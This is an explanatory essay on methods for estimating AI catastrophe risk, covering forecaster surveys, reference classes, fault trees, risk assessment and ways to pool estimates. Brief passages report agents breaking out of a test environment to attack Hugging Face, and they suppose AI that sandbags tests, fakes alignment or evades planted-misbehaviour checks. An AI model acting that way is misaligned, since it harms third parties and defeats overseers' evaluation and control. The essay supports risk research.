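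The superforecasters gave a median probability of 2.13%, and the domain experts 12%, that by 2100 AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity within five years. For extinction caused by AI by 2100, Grace and colleagues cite medians of 0.38% for the superforecasters, 3% for AI experts, 2% for nuclear and biological risk experts, and 4.75% for people who study existential risk in general. The AI experts' median has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.5% to 10%.

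The experts and superforecasters seem to have disagreed mainly about how likely an AI catastrophe is, and much less about whether one would end in extinction. The experts' median probability of a catastrophe was nearly six times the superforecasters' (12% against 2.13%). When each group's extinction median is divided by its catastrophe median, the experts' medians imply a 25% chance that a catastrophe would end in extinction (3 / 12), and the superforecasters' imply 18% (0.38 / 2.13). These figures are approximate, since a ratio of medians needn't match what any individual believes. They still suggest that arguing about whether survivors could hold out in remote places would do little to settle the dispute. In the superforecasters' answers on Carlsmith's premises, by contrast, most of the gap came from the later steps.

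In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute, which had organized the tournament, ran another study with fewer people and much more time. It recruited eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and eleven domain experts who were concerned about AI. Over eight weeks they read background material, debated online and talked on video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. The sceptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Many participants said their changes had nothing to do with the arguments they had heard.

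The institute chose people who disagreed strongly, so neither 0.12% nor 20% is an estimate of what superforecasters or AI experts in general believe. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and others in the effective altruism community suggested the concerned participants. The project can show why a disagreement like this persists after so much discussion.

Misunderstanding doesn't seem to be the main reason. The institute found that each group could summarize the other's arguments well, although a commenter noticed that the sceptics' summary left out the first point on the concerned group's list, that survival requires many things to go right. The groups also agreed that powerful AI is likely, with the sceptics giving a 90% chance and the concerned group 88% that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive work. But the concerned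 group's median forecast for when AI would replace humans as the main force determining the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450.

Participants also looked for cruxes, which are questions that will be answered by 2030 and would change people's estimates of the risk by 2100. One of the best was whether METR, an organization that tests AI systems, or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Participants expected the answer to close only about 1.2 points of a 22.7-point gap, though. The sceptics cared about real demonstrations of dangerous behaviour, while the concerned group mostly wanted to know how alignment research was going, so the same news often mattered much more to one side than to the other.

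In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of an isolated test environment and attacked the company Hugging Face. According to Smartmania, an investigation by METR and Redwood Research found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part. This is a real demonstration of the sort the sceptics had asked for, though it isn't the same as agents copying themselves or resisting shutdown. The institute could learn a lot by asking the same 22 people the original questions again.

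The disagreement shrank when the institute asked about a wider range of outcomes and a longer period. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years. So the sceptics also think AI could do serious harm, but they expect it to come more slowly and to take forms other than extinction. A model with a deadline of 2100 leaves out most of that harm.

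The remaining disagreement was largely about which past cases to start from. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted long theoretical arguments about the future. The concerned group started from what has happened to less intelligent species when a more intelligent one arrived.

### Past cases

A reference class is a set of past cases that resemble the one in question. To estimate how late a new railway will open, for example, a planner might look at how late other railways opened and then adjust for how this one differs. Superhuman AI has no earlier cases, so the modeller has to decide which events are similar enough to count.

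Freitas-Groff collected dozens of candidates in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*. They give a starting probability of human extinction from AGI by 2070 of 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on how one interprets and combines them. The table shows his weighted averages for five kinds of case over fifty years, and the highest estimate for each kind.

| Past cases | What he measures | Average | Highest |
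|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival of a more intelligent species | share of other species that die out | 6.7% | 67% |
| Earlier threatening inventions | chance that one causes extinction | 3.9% | 6.3% |
| Consumer products | share with a serious defect | 2.3% | 58.5% |
| AI systems to date | chance of an accident that kills 8 billion | 0.07% | 0.10% |
| Known extinction threats, such as asteroids | chance of human extinction | 0.005% | 0.056% |

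The highest average is more than a thousand times the lowest. Some rows are also much weaker evidence than others. A car recall is very different from the extinction of a species, and Freitas-Groff gives the product figures little weight. He gives the most weight to the arrival of intelligent species, followed by the known extinction threats, which are the top and bottom rows of the table.

After choosing a row, the modeller still has to define the cases in it. About half of all species of megafauna (large animals such as mammoths) went extinct after humans reached them. If humans are the only relevant example of a more intelligent species, the rate is 50%. But the other great apes are intelligent too, and as far as Freitas-Groff knows, none of them has wiped out another species. Averaging over all eight great ape species gives 50% / 8 = 6.25%, and averaging over about 450 primate species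 gives 0.11%. The three rates differ only in which animals count as similar to superhuman AI.

The case for 50% is that AI far more capable than people would resemble humans arriving among mammoths much more than a new species of gibbon. However, the mammoths didn't design the humans, and humanity is more numerous and widespread than any large animal that humans wiped out. The extinctions also took tens of thousands of years. Freitas-Groff assumes that AI would act faster than people did and uses estimates of computing power to work out how much faster. The fifty-year risk figures depend on that assumption.

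Earlier inventions raise a different difficulty, since none of them has caused human extinction. A rate of zero would imply that no invention ever could, so Freitas-Groff uses a standard correction, a Beta(0.5, 0.5) prior. In effect, it adds half an extinction and half a survival to the record before counting. After *n* threatening inventions and no extinctions, the estimated chance for the next one is:

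0.5 / (n + 1)

If there have been seven broad categories of threatening invention, this gives 0.5 / 8 = 6.25%. If someone instead counts 81 separate inventions, it gives 0.5 / 82 = 0.61%. These are close to the highest and lowest figures he reports for this class, so much of that range could come from how inventions are counted, such as whether nuclear weapons are one invention or several. Adding half an extinction is also a choice. Adding one extinction and one survival instead would give 11% and 1.2%, nearly double. A more serious problem is that if an earlier invention had killed everyone, nobody would be here to count it, so the record would show no extinctions however dangerous inventions are.

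Critics call this kind of dispute "reference class tennis", in which each side keeps serving the class that suits it. Freitas-Groff replies that some classes are still more plausible than others, and that the exercise at least reveals which comparison a high or low estimate depends on. That is a fair defence of using reference classes to understand a disagreement. It doesn't help much with choosing a number, because the choice of class can matter more than any later evidence. Suppose new evidence is three times as likely if AI is going to cause extinction as if it isn't. It would raise a starting probability of 4% to about 11%, but it would raise 0.03% only to 0.09%. (Four per cent and 0.03% are roughly the averages Freitas-Groff gets from the same fifty-year estimates using two different kinds of mean.)

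His figures assume that superhuman AI appears, and they cover the first fifty years after it does. That period would end in 2070 only if superhuman AI had appeared in 2020. A forecaster who does use one of these figures as a prior therefore has to multiply it by her own probability that superhuman AI appears, and allow for the number of years left before her deadline when it arrives.

For disempowerment, Freitas-Groff uses different evidence, such as the share of land that humans use and the share of the economy that governments control. This evidence suggests that AGI would come to control between 5% and 60% of the resources people have now. He expects the probability of existential catastrophe to lie between this range and the one for extinction. But a share of resources isn't a probability. AI systems might run a third of the economy on people's instructions without reducing human influence.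 If they controlled a small but essential part of it, such as the electricity supply, people might be unable to take control back.

### Asking language models

In November 2026, Kauk put the general question from the 2023 survey to 241 language models from 33 developers. Each model answered five times at each of its reasoning settings, giving a probability, a 90% interval, a primary cause and a short explanation each time. At default settings, the models' median probability was 10.0% and the mean was 10.2%. The middle 90% of models answered between 3.5% and 15.8%, compared with 0% to 70% for the human researchers.

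The standard deviation, a measure of how widely answers spread around their mean, was 4.6 percentage points for the models and 23 for the researchers. Part of this difference arises because Kauk averaged five answers from each model, while each researcher gave only one. Based on his reliability figures, single answers from the models would have had a standard deviation of roughly 6 points, which is still far below the researchers' 23.

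Models learn from much the same text, so the 241 answers aren't independent estimates of the risk. Treating them as independent would give their mean a standard error of 4.6 / √241, or about 0.3 points, which would make the estimate look more precise than it is. The shared text includes polls of experts and may include this survey itself, and in 18% of the answers, the explanation mentioned surveys, experts, forecasters or the like. Kauk therefore thinks the 10% probably reflects an average of what people have written, shaped by the way developers train models to respond, and warns that AI systems may convey a consensus that doesn't exist among humans.

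Even a little shared error can undo the advantage of a large sample. If every pair of estimates has errors with correlation ρ, *n* estimates are only as informative as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, the 241 models are as informative as about two independent estimates. Nobody knows the real correlation, but the possibility of shared error is a good reason not to treat the models as 241 more experts in a survey. If the models are repeating what experts have written, the modeller would also be counting the same opinions twice.

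Two results are harder to explain as models repeating published estimates. More expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher estimates, from 7.0% for a typical model at the cheap end to 13.2% at the expensive end. Longer reasoning hardly changed a model's best estimate but raised the upper end of its interval. Both results could mean that analysing the risk better gives more reason for concern. They could equally mean that better models reproduce the published estimates more accurately, or that their developers trained them differently. Kauk suggests withholding published estimates from a model's training data to see whether its answer changes, which would be a much better test than asking more models.

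The language models' answers about causes need just as much care. They chose loss of control over AI as the primary cause in 88% of answers and almost never chose malicious use. But each language model had to choose a single cause, so these answers don't justify assigning 88% of the 10% risk to loss of control or dropping misuse from a composite model. A language model that estimated a 4% risk from loss of control, 3% from competition and 3% from misuse would have answered "loss of control" every time, even though most of the risk it estimated came from the other two causes.

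## Tying the variables to measurements and engineering risk methods

Nuclear engineers can estimate how often a reactor will melt down, even though meltdowns are rare, because pumps, valves and operators fail often enough to count. Several research groups are trying to adapt these methods to AI, using test results and incident reports to replace some of the guesswork. So far they have had more success with the early steps towards a catastrophe than with the late ones.

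### Fault trees, event trees and Bayesian networks

A fault tree starts from an unwanted outcome, called the top event, and works backwards to its causes. Causes under an AND gate must all occur to produce the event above them, while any one cause under an OR gate is enough. An event tree works forwards from a single initiating event and branches wherever a safeguard or operator might succeed or fail. In the nuclear example in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), the initiating event is a reactor losing its coolant, and the branches lead to core damage or a safe shutdown.

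Suppose a university lets an AI agent maintain its exam records, and the top event is that the agent deletes them and the backup fails. Each year the agent has a 4% chance of deleting the records because it misunderstands an instruction, and a 1% chance of doing so because someone tricks it. These causes go under an OR gate, so if they are independent, the chance of deletion is 1 − 0.96 × 0.99, or about 5%. If the backup has a 2% chance of failing when needed, the AND gate at the top gives 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.1% a year.

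Engineers also look for minimal cut sets, which are the smallest combinations of failures that produce the top event. The two here are a misunderstanding with a failed backup, and a trick with a failed backup. Both include the failed backup, so a better backup reduces the risk from either cause.

An event tree for the same university would start with the deletion. The backup has a 98% chance of working, in which case the university loses only a day. If it fails, staff might have a 70% chance of rebuilding the records from paper copies. The 5% annual chance of deletion then divides into 4.9% for a short interruption, 0.07% for a slow reconstruction and 0.03% for permanent loss.

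A Bayesian network is a diagram of variables with arrows showing which ones affect which. For each variable, the modeller gives probabilities that depend on the variables with arrows pointing to it. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the university's technicians have given the agent access to the backup, and that this access raises the backup's chance of failing after a deletion from 2% to 50%. The overall chance that the backup fails after a deletion is then 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.02 = 6.8%, and the probability of the top event rises from 0.1% to 0.34%. The modeller can also reason backwards. If the university loses both copies, the probability that the agent had access to the backup rises from 10% to 74% (0.05 / 0.068), assuming that access doesn't affect the chance of the original deletion.

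### Adapting the methods to AI

*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) reviews these methods for the research organization SaferAI. It argues that AI researchers tend either to describe routes to harm without estimating the risk or to measure AI systems without explaining how harm would follow. A capability score is an input to a risk model, but many published assessments stop at the score. The paper recommends mapping each route with a fault tree or event tree, converting the map into a Bayesian network so that the steps can depend on one another, and filling the gaps with structured expert judgement. Modellers would then revise the network as new test results and incidents come in.

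One of the review's examples is a "bow-tie", which joins a fault tree and an event tree at a critical event, in this case people losing effective control over a powerful AI agent. The left side shows causes, such as an AI that pretends to be aligned, and barriers that might prevent the loss of control, such as limits on computing power. The right side shows consequences, up to a global catastrophe, and barriers that might contain them, such as an internationally coordinated shutdown. The modeller has to decide whether each safeguard would act before or after control is lost. A shutdown plan belongs on the right, so it shouldn't lower her estimate of the chance of losing control.

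Touzet and colleagues also warn against treating repeated attempts as independent. If an AI filter blocks a hundred phishing emails, the attackers learn from the failures and write a better one. A model that gives every email the same chance of success will underestimate the chance that one eventually gets through.

Some researchers doubt that these trees suit AI. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) uses System-Theoretic Process Analysis instead of fault trees, event trees and bow-ties. This method maps who or what controls a system and looks for control actions that would be unsafe. For example, an automated filter might approve a disguised dangerous request while the human who could overrule it is slow to respond. Testing only the AI model wouldn't reveal that delay. The method doesn't give probabilities, so a forecaster would use it to find missing branches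 and then estimate their probabilities another way.

### A fault tree for superintelligence

Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, drew an early fault tree of this kind, which a journal published in 2017. Its top event is a global catastrophe caused by a superintelligence that has gained the power to dominate the world. Six conditions must all hold:

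- An AI can become superintelligent by repeatedly improving itself.
- People build an AI able to start that process.
- Containment fails.
- People's attempts to make the AI's goals safe fail.
- The AI doesn't make its own goals safe.
- Nothing deters the AI from causing the catastrophe.

Barrett and Baum assign no probabilities, because they consider many of the inputs too uncertain to quantify without much more research. Their tree still helps a modeller see how much the result depends on the choice of gates. They use an "AND/OR?" gate where they don't know whether safe goals require measures built in before the AI starts improving itself, measures taken while it does so, or both. If each kind of measure independently has a 40% chance of failing, the chance of unsafe goals is 16% if either kind is enough for safety, because both must fail, and 64% if both are needed, because one failure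 is enough. A modeller who considers the two possibilities equally likely would use the average, 40%.

Modelers can easily choose the wrong gate. Barrett and Baum write that containment fails if the limits on self-improvement fail *or* if containment of the resulting superintelligence fails, but their next sentence describes an AI that becomes superintelligent *and* isn't contained. If the two failures have chances of 50% and 20%, an OR gate gives 60% and an AND gate gives 10%. The AND gate fits their scenario better, since the AI has to get past both barriers.

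The analysis also assumes that humanity's loss of control over its own destiny is not in itself a catastrophe. Anyone who counts permanent disempowerment as an existential catastrophe would need to add a branch for it.

### Probabilistic risk assessment

Probabilistic risk assessment is an engineering method for listing the ways a system could cause harm and estimating how likely and how severe each would be. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) explain in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* why the method can't simply be copied from the nuclear industry. Engineers can assess a power grid by finding out how often its generators, transformers and breakers fail and combining the rates, but nobody can divide a neural network into parts like these. Developers also keep retraining their systems, and an AI may fail in a way nobody anticipated.

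In their version, assessors examine an AI system's capabilities, its specialist knowledge, the tools and connections available to it, and the parts of society it could affect. For each item, they ask what harm would become possible if that item alone reached its highest plausible level. They then trace the routes to harm and place each one in a broad band of likelihood and severity. The method gives up precision for breadth, on the view that "a mediocre answer to the right question" is better than an excellent answer to the wrong one.

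Touzet and colleagues quote the formula the framework suggests for likelihood:

P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse given the capability) × P(harm given misuse)

The formula applies the chain rule correctly, but it covers only misuse. Harm that an AI causes without a malicious user needs a separate calculation. Assessors also have to supply the probabilities themselves, so two teams could both follow the framework correctly and reach estimates that differ by a factor of ten or more.

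### What the cyber-misuse models quantified

SaferAI's *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents Bayesian networks for nine kinds of attack, from amateur phishing to state espionage. Each network estimates the expected annual loss by multiplying the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage from a success.

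In an invented example, 100 groups each make 20 attempts a year. Each attempt has a 5% chance of success, and each success causes $200,000 of damage, so the expected damage is $20 million a year. If AI raised the number of groups by 20%, attempts per group by 25%, the chance of success by 20% (to 6%) and damage per success by 10%, the expected damage would nearly double, to $39.6 million a year, even though none of these increases would look alarming by itself.

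To estimate the chance of success, the team divided each attack into steps and asked for the probability of succeeding at each step given success at the previous one. These probabilities are enough only if reaching a step means having completed all the earlier ones. Otherwise, by the chain rule, each probability must be conditional on success at every earlier step.

The team linked the model to AI through benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. Experts looked at a task and estimated each factor in the model, assuming attackers had an AI that could do that task. Collecting these estimates is slow. Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts the team approached agreed to take part, and a single scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies, required 50 estimates from each. For the other eight scenarios, the team used the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 to simulate five different experts.

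In seven of the nine scenarios, attackers with the best AI of late 2025 caused a higher expected loss than attackers without AI. The exceptions were espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies, where the estimated loss fell. One reason was that the simulated experts expected current AI tools to hinder attackers in some respects. Part of the fall was probably also an artefact of the simulated experts' ranges, which were often narrower than those in the original estimates. A small chance of enormous damage raises the average loss, so narrowing the range to exclude extreme cases lowers the average, even if nobody thinks the typical attack has become less harmful.

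The team could compare human and simulated experts on the small-company scenario. Their probabilities differed by 6% on average, but the simulated experts' answers were up to 70% lower for quantities such as the number of attackers. The humans' estimates also implied a much larger increase in total risk, in some cases by more than a factor of ten. The results for the other eight scenarios may therefore be too low. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions and consider them more useful for comparing risks.

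Expected loss in dollars is a reasonable measure of ransomware risk but a poor measure of extinction risk. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) points out that if an AI system has even a negligible chance of causing an existential catastrophe, the severity of the harm appears to be infinite. Infinity multiplied by 1% or by 0.0001% is still infinity, so expected loss can't distinguish a dangerous system from a fairly safe one. A model of extinction risk avoids this problem by fixing the outcome and estimating only its probability.

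### What can be measured for each variable

The evidence available in 2026 included capability tests, incident reports, data on how people use AI systems, and "uplift studies", which measure how much AI helps people cause harm. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) argues that risk models must combine all of these.

Capability is the easiest of the four variables to measure. Cybench, one of the benchmarks Murray and colleagues used, has 40 cybersecurity puzzles. GPT-4o solved 12.5% of them in May 2024, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 55% in autumn 2025. The benchmark also records the fastest human team's time on each puzzle, which can be used to estimate roughly how long a task an AI can complete. Task length is only a rough guide to difficulty, because some long puzzles are merely tedious. On BountyBench, which uses 40 real software vulnerabilities, the best score Murray and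 colleagues used in their models was also 12.5%. Newer systems have probably done better on both benchmarks.

Someone still has to judge what these scores imply for real attacks, and Murray and colleagues know of no objective data that would settle that question. A benchmark also stops being informative once AI systems can do all its tasks. Touzet and colleagues add that future systems might deliberately perform badly in tests, which would make the scores misleadingly low.

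The evidence on alignment is misbehaviour in tests and real incidents. More than half of the OpenAI agents in the July 2026 test joined the attack on Hugging Face, but a modeller can't use that share as the chance that an AI agent will attack someone. The agents were in the same test at the same time, so the incident is closer to one observation than to hundreds. Incident reports also don't count the runs in which nothing went wrong, and a modeller needs that count to calculate a rate.

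Clean test results also leave considerable uncertainty. An AI that misbehaved in 0.3% of tasks would have a 5% chance of passing all of 1,000 independent tests. If users then gave it a million tasks a day, it would misbehave about 3,000 times a day. That calculation assumes that the AI behaves the same way in use as in testing, and Touzet and colleagues doubt that laboratory results can establish this.

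To measure control, testers can try to get past a system's safeguards, or plant examples of misbehaviour and count how many the overseers catch. If they catch 95%, the other 5% is the chance of missing a typical planted example, but an AI trying to avoid detection wouldn't choose a typical one. Control also depends on what people do after an alarm, which a detection rate doesn't measure. Murray and colleagues left safeguards out of their risk models and assumed that attackers have full access to the AI's dangerous capabilities, because people were still finding ways around the safeguards on leading AI models. They suggest adding a factor for the chance that an attacker gets such access. If that chance were 30% for every attacker, the expected loss from AI-assisted attacks would fall by 70%.

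The environment is the hardest variable to measure as a whole. Companies know how many people use their systems, and police and security firms collect data on crime, but attackers rarely publicize their failures and victims often keep attacks secret to protect their reputations. Murray and colleagues had to rely on some data that were two or three years old. They also didn't model how defenders would respond, because they thought attackers would probably adopt AI faster.

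Institutional preparedness is even harder to express as a number. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* notes that in June 2026 there was still no established risk-management standard for general-purpose AI. A forecaster should probably take that as a bad sign, but she can't infer from it how much to raise her estimate of the chance that governments mishandle a crisis.

### Where the evidence stops

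Nuclear engineers also rely on expert judgement to estimate failure probabilities, but according to Touzet and colleagues, they combine it with historical records and component tests. Suppose tests show that a cooling pump fails once in every hundred times it is needed, and that a reactor melts down only if two such pumps fail together. If the failures are independent, the chance of a meltdown when the pumps are needed is 1 in 10,000. Engineers can calculate this without ever having observed a meltdown, and they can check the assumption of independence by looking for faults that have disabled both pumps at once.

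Nobody has seen the components of the last steps towards an AI catastrophe fail. No dataset records how often a severe AI incident leads to permanent disempowerment or extinction, because neither has ever happened. Murray and colleagues encountered a smaller version of this problem. Their method estimates how much AI increases an existing risk, but for an attack that nobody carries out today, the numbers of attackers and attempts are both zero. Multiplying zero by any increase gives zero, so the modeller has to choose the absolute numbers some other way. The same problem arises for human extinction, because the number of past extinctions is also zero.

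Better measurements of the early steps can't make up for this. Carlsmith's probability for the disempowerment premise was eight times the superforecasters' median. Even if measurements settled every earlier premise and Carlsmith and the superforecasters agreed on the last one, their overall estimates would still differ by a factor of eight.

Some industries require guarantees against the worst outcomes instead of relying on probabilities. Aircraft designers must show that a plane can still climb safely if an engine fails at the worst moment of take-off, however unlikely that is. The US Navy doesn't accept probabilistic estimates as evidence when it certifies that a submarine's hull will stay watertight, because nobody can verify such estimates. Touzet and colleagues want similar guarantees for AI, but developers can't yet provide them because they don't understand the internal workings of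 their systems well enough to prove how those systems will behave.

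## Carrying uncertainty through the calculation

A forecaster who enters 40% for the chance that people fail to stop a dangerous AI system may think 10% and 80% are nearly as plausible. A single final figure, such as Carlsmith's 5%, doesn't show this uncertainty. Statisticians use the term "parameter uncertainty" for doubt about the numbers in a model. To account for it, they replace each number with a distribution, which gives the possible values and how likely each one is, and then calculate the distribution of the result.

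### Simulating a chain

Suppose a forecaster's model has three conditions. For each one, she writes a low, a middle and a high probability, and considers the three equally likely to be right.

| Condition, given the earlier ones | Low | Middle | High | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies build very capable AI | 70% | 80% | 90% | 80% |
| The AI is misaligned | 20% | 50% | 80% | 50% |
| People fail to stop it | 5% | 20% | 80% | 35% |

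A computer picks one value at random from each row and multiplies the three. The first run might pick 80%, 20% and 80%, which gives 12.8%, and the next might pick 70%, 50% and 5%, which gives 1.75%. After several thousand runs, she sorts the results to see how they spread. She could list all 27 combinations here instead, but she would need a simulation if each input could take any value in a range. The median result is 8%. Eight of the combinations give a risk below 3%, and six give one above 25%.

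Her overall probability of catastrophe is the mean of the results, 14%. If she imagined 100 futures for each combination, 378 of the 2,700 would end in catastrophe. Multiplying the means of the three rows also gives 14%, so she could have found this without a simulation. Multiplying the middle values gives only 8%, because her high value for the last condition is much further from the middle than her low one. A modeller who wants to use single numbers should therefore enter means. The simulation is useful for showing how far the estimate could move if she learned more.

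### Froolow's survey

In *'Dissolving' AI Risk* (2022), Froolow applied this method to Carlsmith's model. He entered the essay in a contest run by the Future Fund, a philanthropic fund that offered prizes for arguments that changed its mind about AI. The fund put the risk of catastrophe at 15% if someone invents AGI, and gave 3% as an example of a figure that would make it change direction.

Froolow surveyed 42 readers of LessWrong, the Effective Altruism Forum and the blog Astral Codex Ten, 14 of whom considered themselves at least marginally expert. Each question assumed that someone invents AGI and that the earlier conditions held.

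| Condition | All respondents | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Strong incentives to build and use AGI | 97.2% | 95.1% |
| Aligned systems much harder to build than tempting misaligned ones | 72.8% | 75.6% |
| Nobody deliberately gives AGI a catastrophic task | 62.5% | 69.3% |
| AGI gets the power to do great damage | 85.1% | 85.9% |
| It disempowers roughly all of humanity | 57.0% | 75.9% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 87.2% | 91.1% |
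| Product | 18.7% | 29.6% |

The third condition excludes misuse, because the contest was about AI that escapes human control. The experts differ most from everyone else on disempowerment, a premise on which Carlsmith and the superforecasters also disagree.

For the simulation, Froolow borrowed a method that Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord had used in 2018 to estimate how likely it is that humanity is alone in the universe. Each run picks one respondent's answer to each of the six questions at random and multiplies the answers, which may come from six different people. In 5,000 runs, 33.2% of the simulated worlds had a risk below 1%, just over half had a risk below 3%, and 7.6% had a risk above 35%. Froolow summarized the results as a risk of 1.6% and concluded that we probably live in a low-risk world.

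Low results are common because a high answer can't make up for a low one. Four answers of 60% and one of 10% multiply to 1.3%, and even a sixth answer of 100% doesn't raise the product.

### Which mean is the probability

The 1.6% is a kind of geometric mean. The geometric mean of two numbers is the square root of their product. The ordinary, arithmetic mean of Froolow's 5,000 results is 9.65%, six times the headline figure.

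Several readers objected that only the arithmetic mean is the probability of catastrophe. Suppose the risk is equally likely to be 1% or 36%. Of 200 worlds, the 100 with a 1% risk produce one catastrophe on average, and the other 100 produce 36. The total is 37 in 200, or 18.5%, which is the arithmetic mean. The geometric mean is only 6%, or 7% if you average odds instead of probabilities, as Froolow did. By the same reasoning, 1.6% is too low to be the probability of catastrophe in Froolow's results. If 7.6% of worlds have a risk of at least 35%, those worlds alone contribute at least 0.076 × 0.35 ≈ 2.7%, even if every other world is safe.

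Froolow replied that the distribution matters more than any summary of it, and that the choice between the two means was a side issue. In one of Froolow's analogies, a bad electrician may have wired a house. If so, the house has a 50% chance of catching fire each year; otherwise, the chance is 1%. Even if the average is 10%, the owner shouldn't act as if the risk were 10%. She should rewire the house if the bad electrician worked on it and mostly leave it alone if not, so finding out who did the wiring would help her more than a better estimate of the average. Froolow similarly wants funders to spend more on finding out whether AI risk is high or low.

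That is good advice for the owner, but a fair insurance premium still depends on the 10% until she finds out. Funders who must decide now how much to spend on AI safety are in the same position, so they need the arithmetic mean as well as the distribution.

The simulation also probably doesn't show a distribution of possible worlds. Two respondents could both put the chance of solving alignment at 50%, one because she thinks it depends on luck, and the other because he thinks alignment is either very easy or nearly impossible and doesn't know which. The survey can't distinguish them. The spread of answers shows how much respondents disagree, which needn't match how much the difficulty of alignment might vary. It also doesn't show how much of the risk people can change. A 75% chance that alignment fails might reflect a technical fact, or the chance that careless companies get the technology,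 which governments could reduce.

The method worked better for its original purpose, which was Sandberg and colleagues' estimate of the chance that we are alone in the galaxy. That chance depends on how much of the distribution lies at the low end, and greater uncertainty about the inputs does increase it. If a coin toss decided whether the galaxy had ten billion other civilizations or none, the average would be five billion, but there would still be a 50% chance that we are alone. The probability of an AI catastrophe depends instead on the mean, which doesn't fall just because the inputs are more uncertain.

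Reversing the model makes the mistake easier to see. Suppose a catastrophe requires two conditions, each with a probability equally likely to be 10% or 90%. The four possible products are 1%, 9%, 9% and 81%, so the median risk is 9% and the mean is 25%. Now suppose survival requires two conditions with those same probabilities. The median chance of survival is 9%, so the median risk is 91%, while the mean risk is 75%. If both inputs had been exactly 50%, the risk would have been 25% in the first model and 75% in the second. The uncertainty therefore leaves both means unchanged, but lowers the median risk from 25% to 9% in the first model and raises it from 75% to 91% in the second. A forecaster who reports medians could make the same uncertainty look reassuring or alarming by choosing whether to list conditions for catastrophe or for survival.

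### When the inputs move together

The mean of 25% in the last example assumes that the two inputs vary independently. If they are always both 10% or both 90%, the possible products are 1% and 81%, and the mean is 41%. In general, for two uncertain inputs X and Y:

mean of XY = (mean of X) × (mean of Y) + covariance of X and Y

The covariance measures how much the two inputs rise and fall together. It is zero when they are independent and 0.16 when they match perfectly, which accounts for the difference between 0.25 and 0.41. If one input were always high when the other was low, the covariance would be −0.16 and the mean would be 0.09.

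For example, if a forecaster is unsure how competent governments are, that doubt affects her estimates for several steps. To account for this, she can have the computer first choose at random whether governments are competent, then pick values for those steps that are consistent with that choice.

Froolow's method does not preserve such links, because it combines answers from different people. Suppose one respondent gives 20% for each of the six conditions and another gives 90%. Multiplying each person's own answers gives close to zero for the first and 53% for the second, a mean of 27%. If the method instead draws each answer at random from either person, the mean product falls to 0.55⁶, or 2.8%.

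Froolow called the method "incredibly brittle to correlated parameters" and, when readers asked, worked out what happens if each respondent's answers stay together.

| How the six answers are combined | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean (of odds) |
|---|---|---|
| Each respondent's own answers | 17.3% | 2.3% |
| Answers mixed at random | 9.65% | 1.6% |

Mixing different people's answers seems to have cut the arithmetic mean by nearly half, although missing answers make the comparison inexact. Froolow didn't think an error of that size mattered much when people are uncertain by a factor of ten or more, but it would matter to a funder whose decision depends on whether the risk is 10% or 17%. Whether to keep each person's answers together depends on why they are correlated. If optimists are optimistic about every step because they expect competent governments, the correlation belongs in the model.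 If they just tend to write down low numbers, mixing removes some of the noise.

A few very low answers also pulled the headline estimate down a lot. When Froolow removed extreme answers, including the lowest tenth for each question, the geometric mean rose from 1.6% to about 7%.

### Averaging people who disagree

A modeller with several experts' estimates for one input can combine them by averaging the probabilities or by taking the geometric mean of the odds. Odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so 10% is 1 to 9 and 1% is 1 to 99. The average of these two probabilities is 5.5%, while the geometric mean of their odds is about 1 to 30, or a probability of 3.2%.

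The two methods give similar results when experts roughly agree, but Carlsmith's reviewers gave estimates of the total risk ranging from 0.00002% to 77%. The average of those two probabilities is 38.5%, while the geometric mean of their odds corresponds to a probability of 0.08%, nearly 500 times lower. The optimist's degree of confidence has almost no effect on the first result, whereas one extremely low estimate can outweigh a high one in the second.

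*Average probabilities, not log odds* argues for averaging probabilities. Suppose exactly one of three things will happen, and each of three experts gives 50% to a different outcome and 25% to each of the others. Averaging log odds gives each outcome about 32.5%, so the total is about 97%. A modeller could scale the three figures so that they add up to 100%, but then her probability for the first outcome would depend on whether she had also asked about the other two. Averaging probabilities gives each outcome a third. It is the right method if one expert is correct and the modeller has no idea which.

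Replies to that essay give cases where averaging probabilities works badly. If nine people say a lottery ticket has one chance in 100 million of winning and another person says one in ten, the average is about 1%, which would make the ticket look like a bargain. The geometric mean of the odds gives roughly one in 20 million. Another reply describes a simulation in which experts look at the same developing evidence at different times. Those who look later have more information and tend to give more extreme forecasts, so a method that gives extreme forecasts more influence does better.

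There are also theoretical arguments for averaging odds. If two experts agree about how strongly new evidence supports a claim, the modeller should get the same result whether she combines their estimates before or after updating on that evidence. Suppose the experts start at 1% and 10%, and the evidence triples the odds. Averaging odds gives 9.1% in either order. Averaging probabilities gives 14.9% if she combines first and 14.0% if she updates first. *Support for Geometric Pooling* cites a related proof that, when experts start from the same prior, a weighted average of their probabilities can't in general match what an ideal reasoner would conclude from hearing their opinions.

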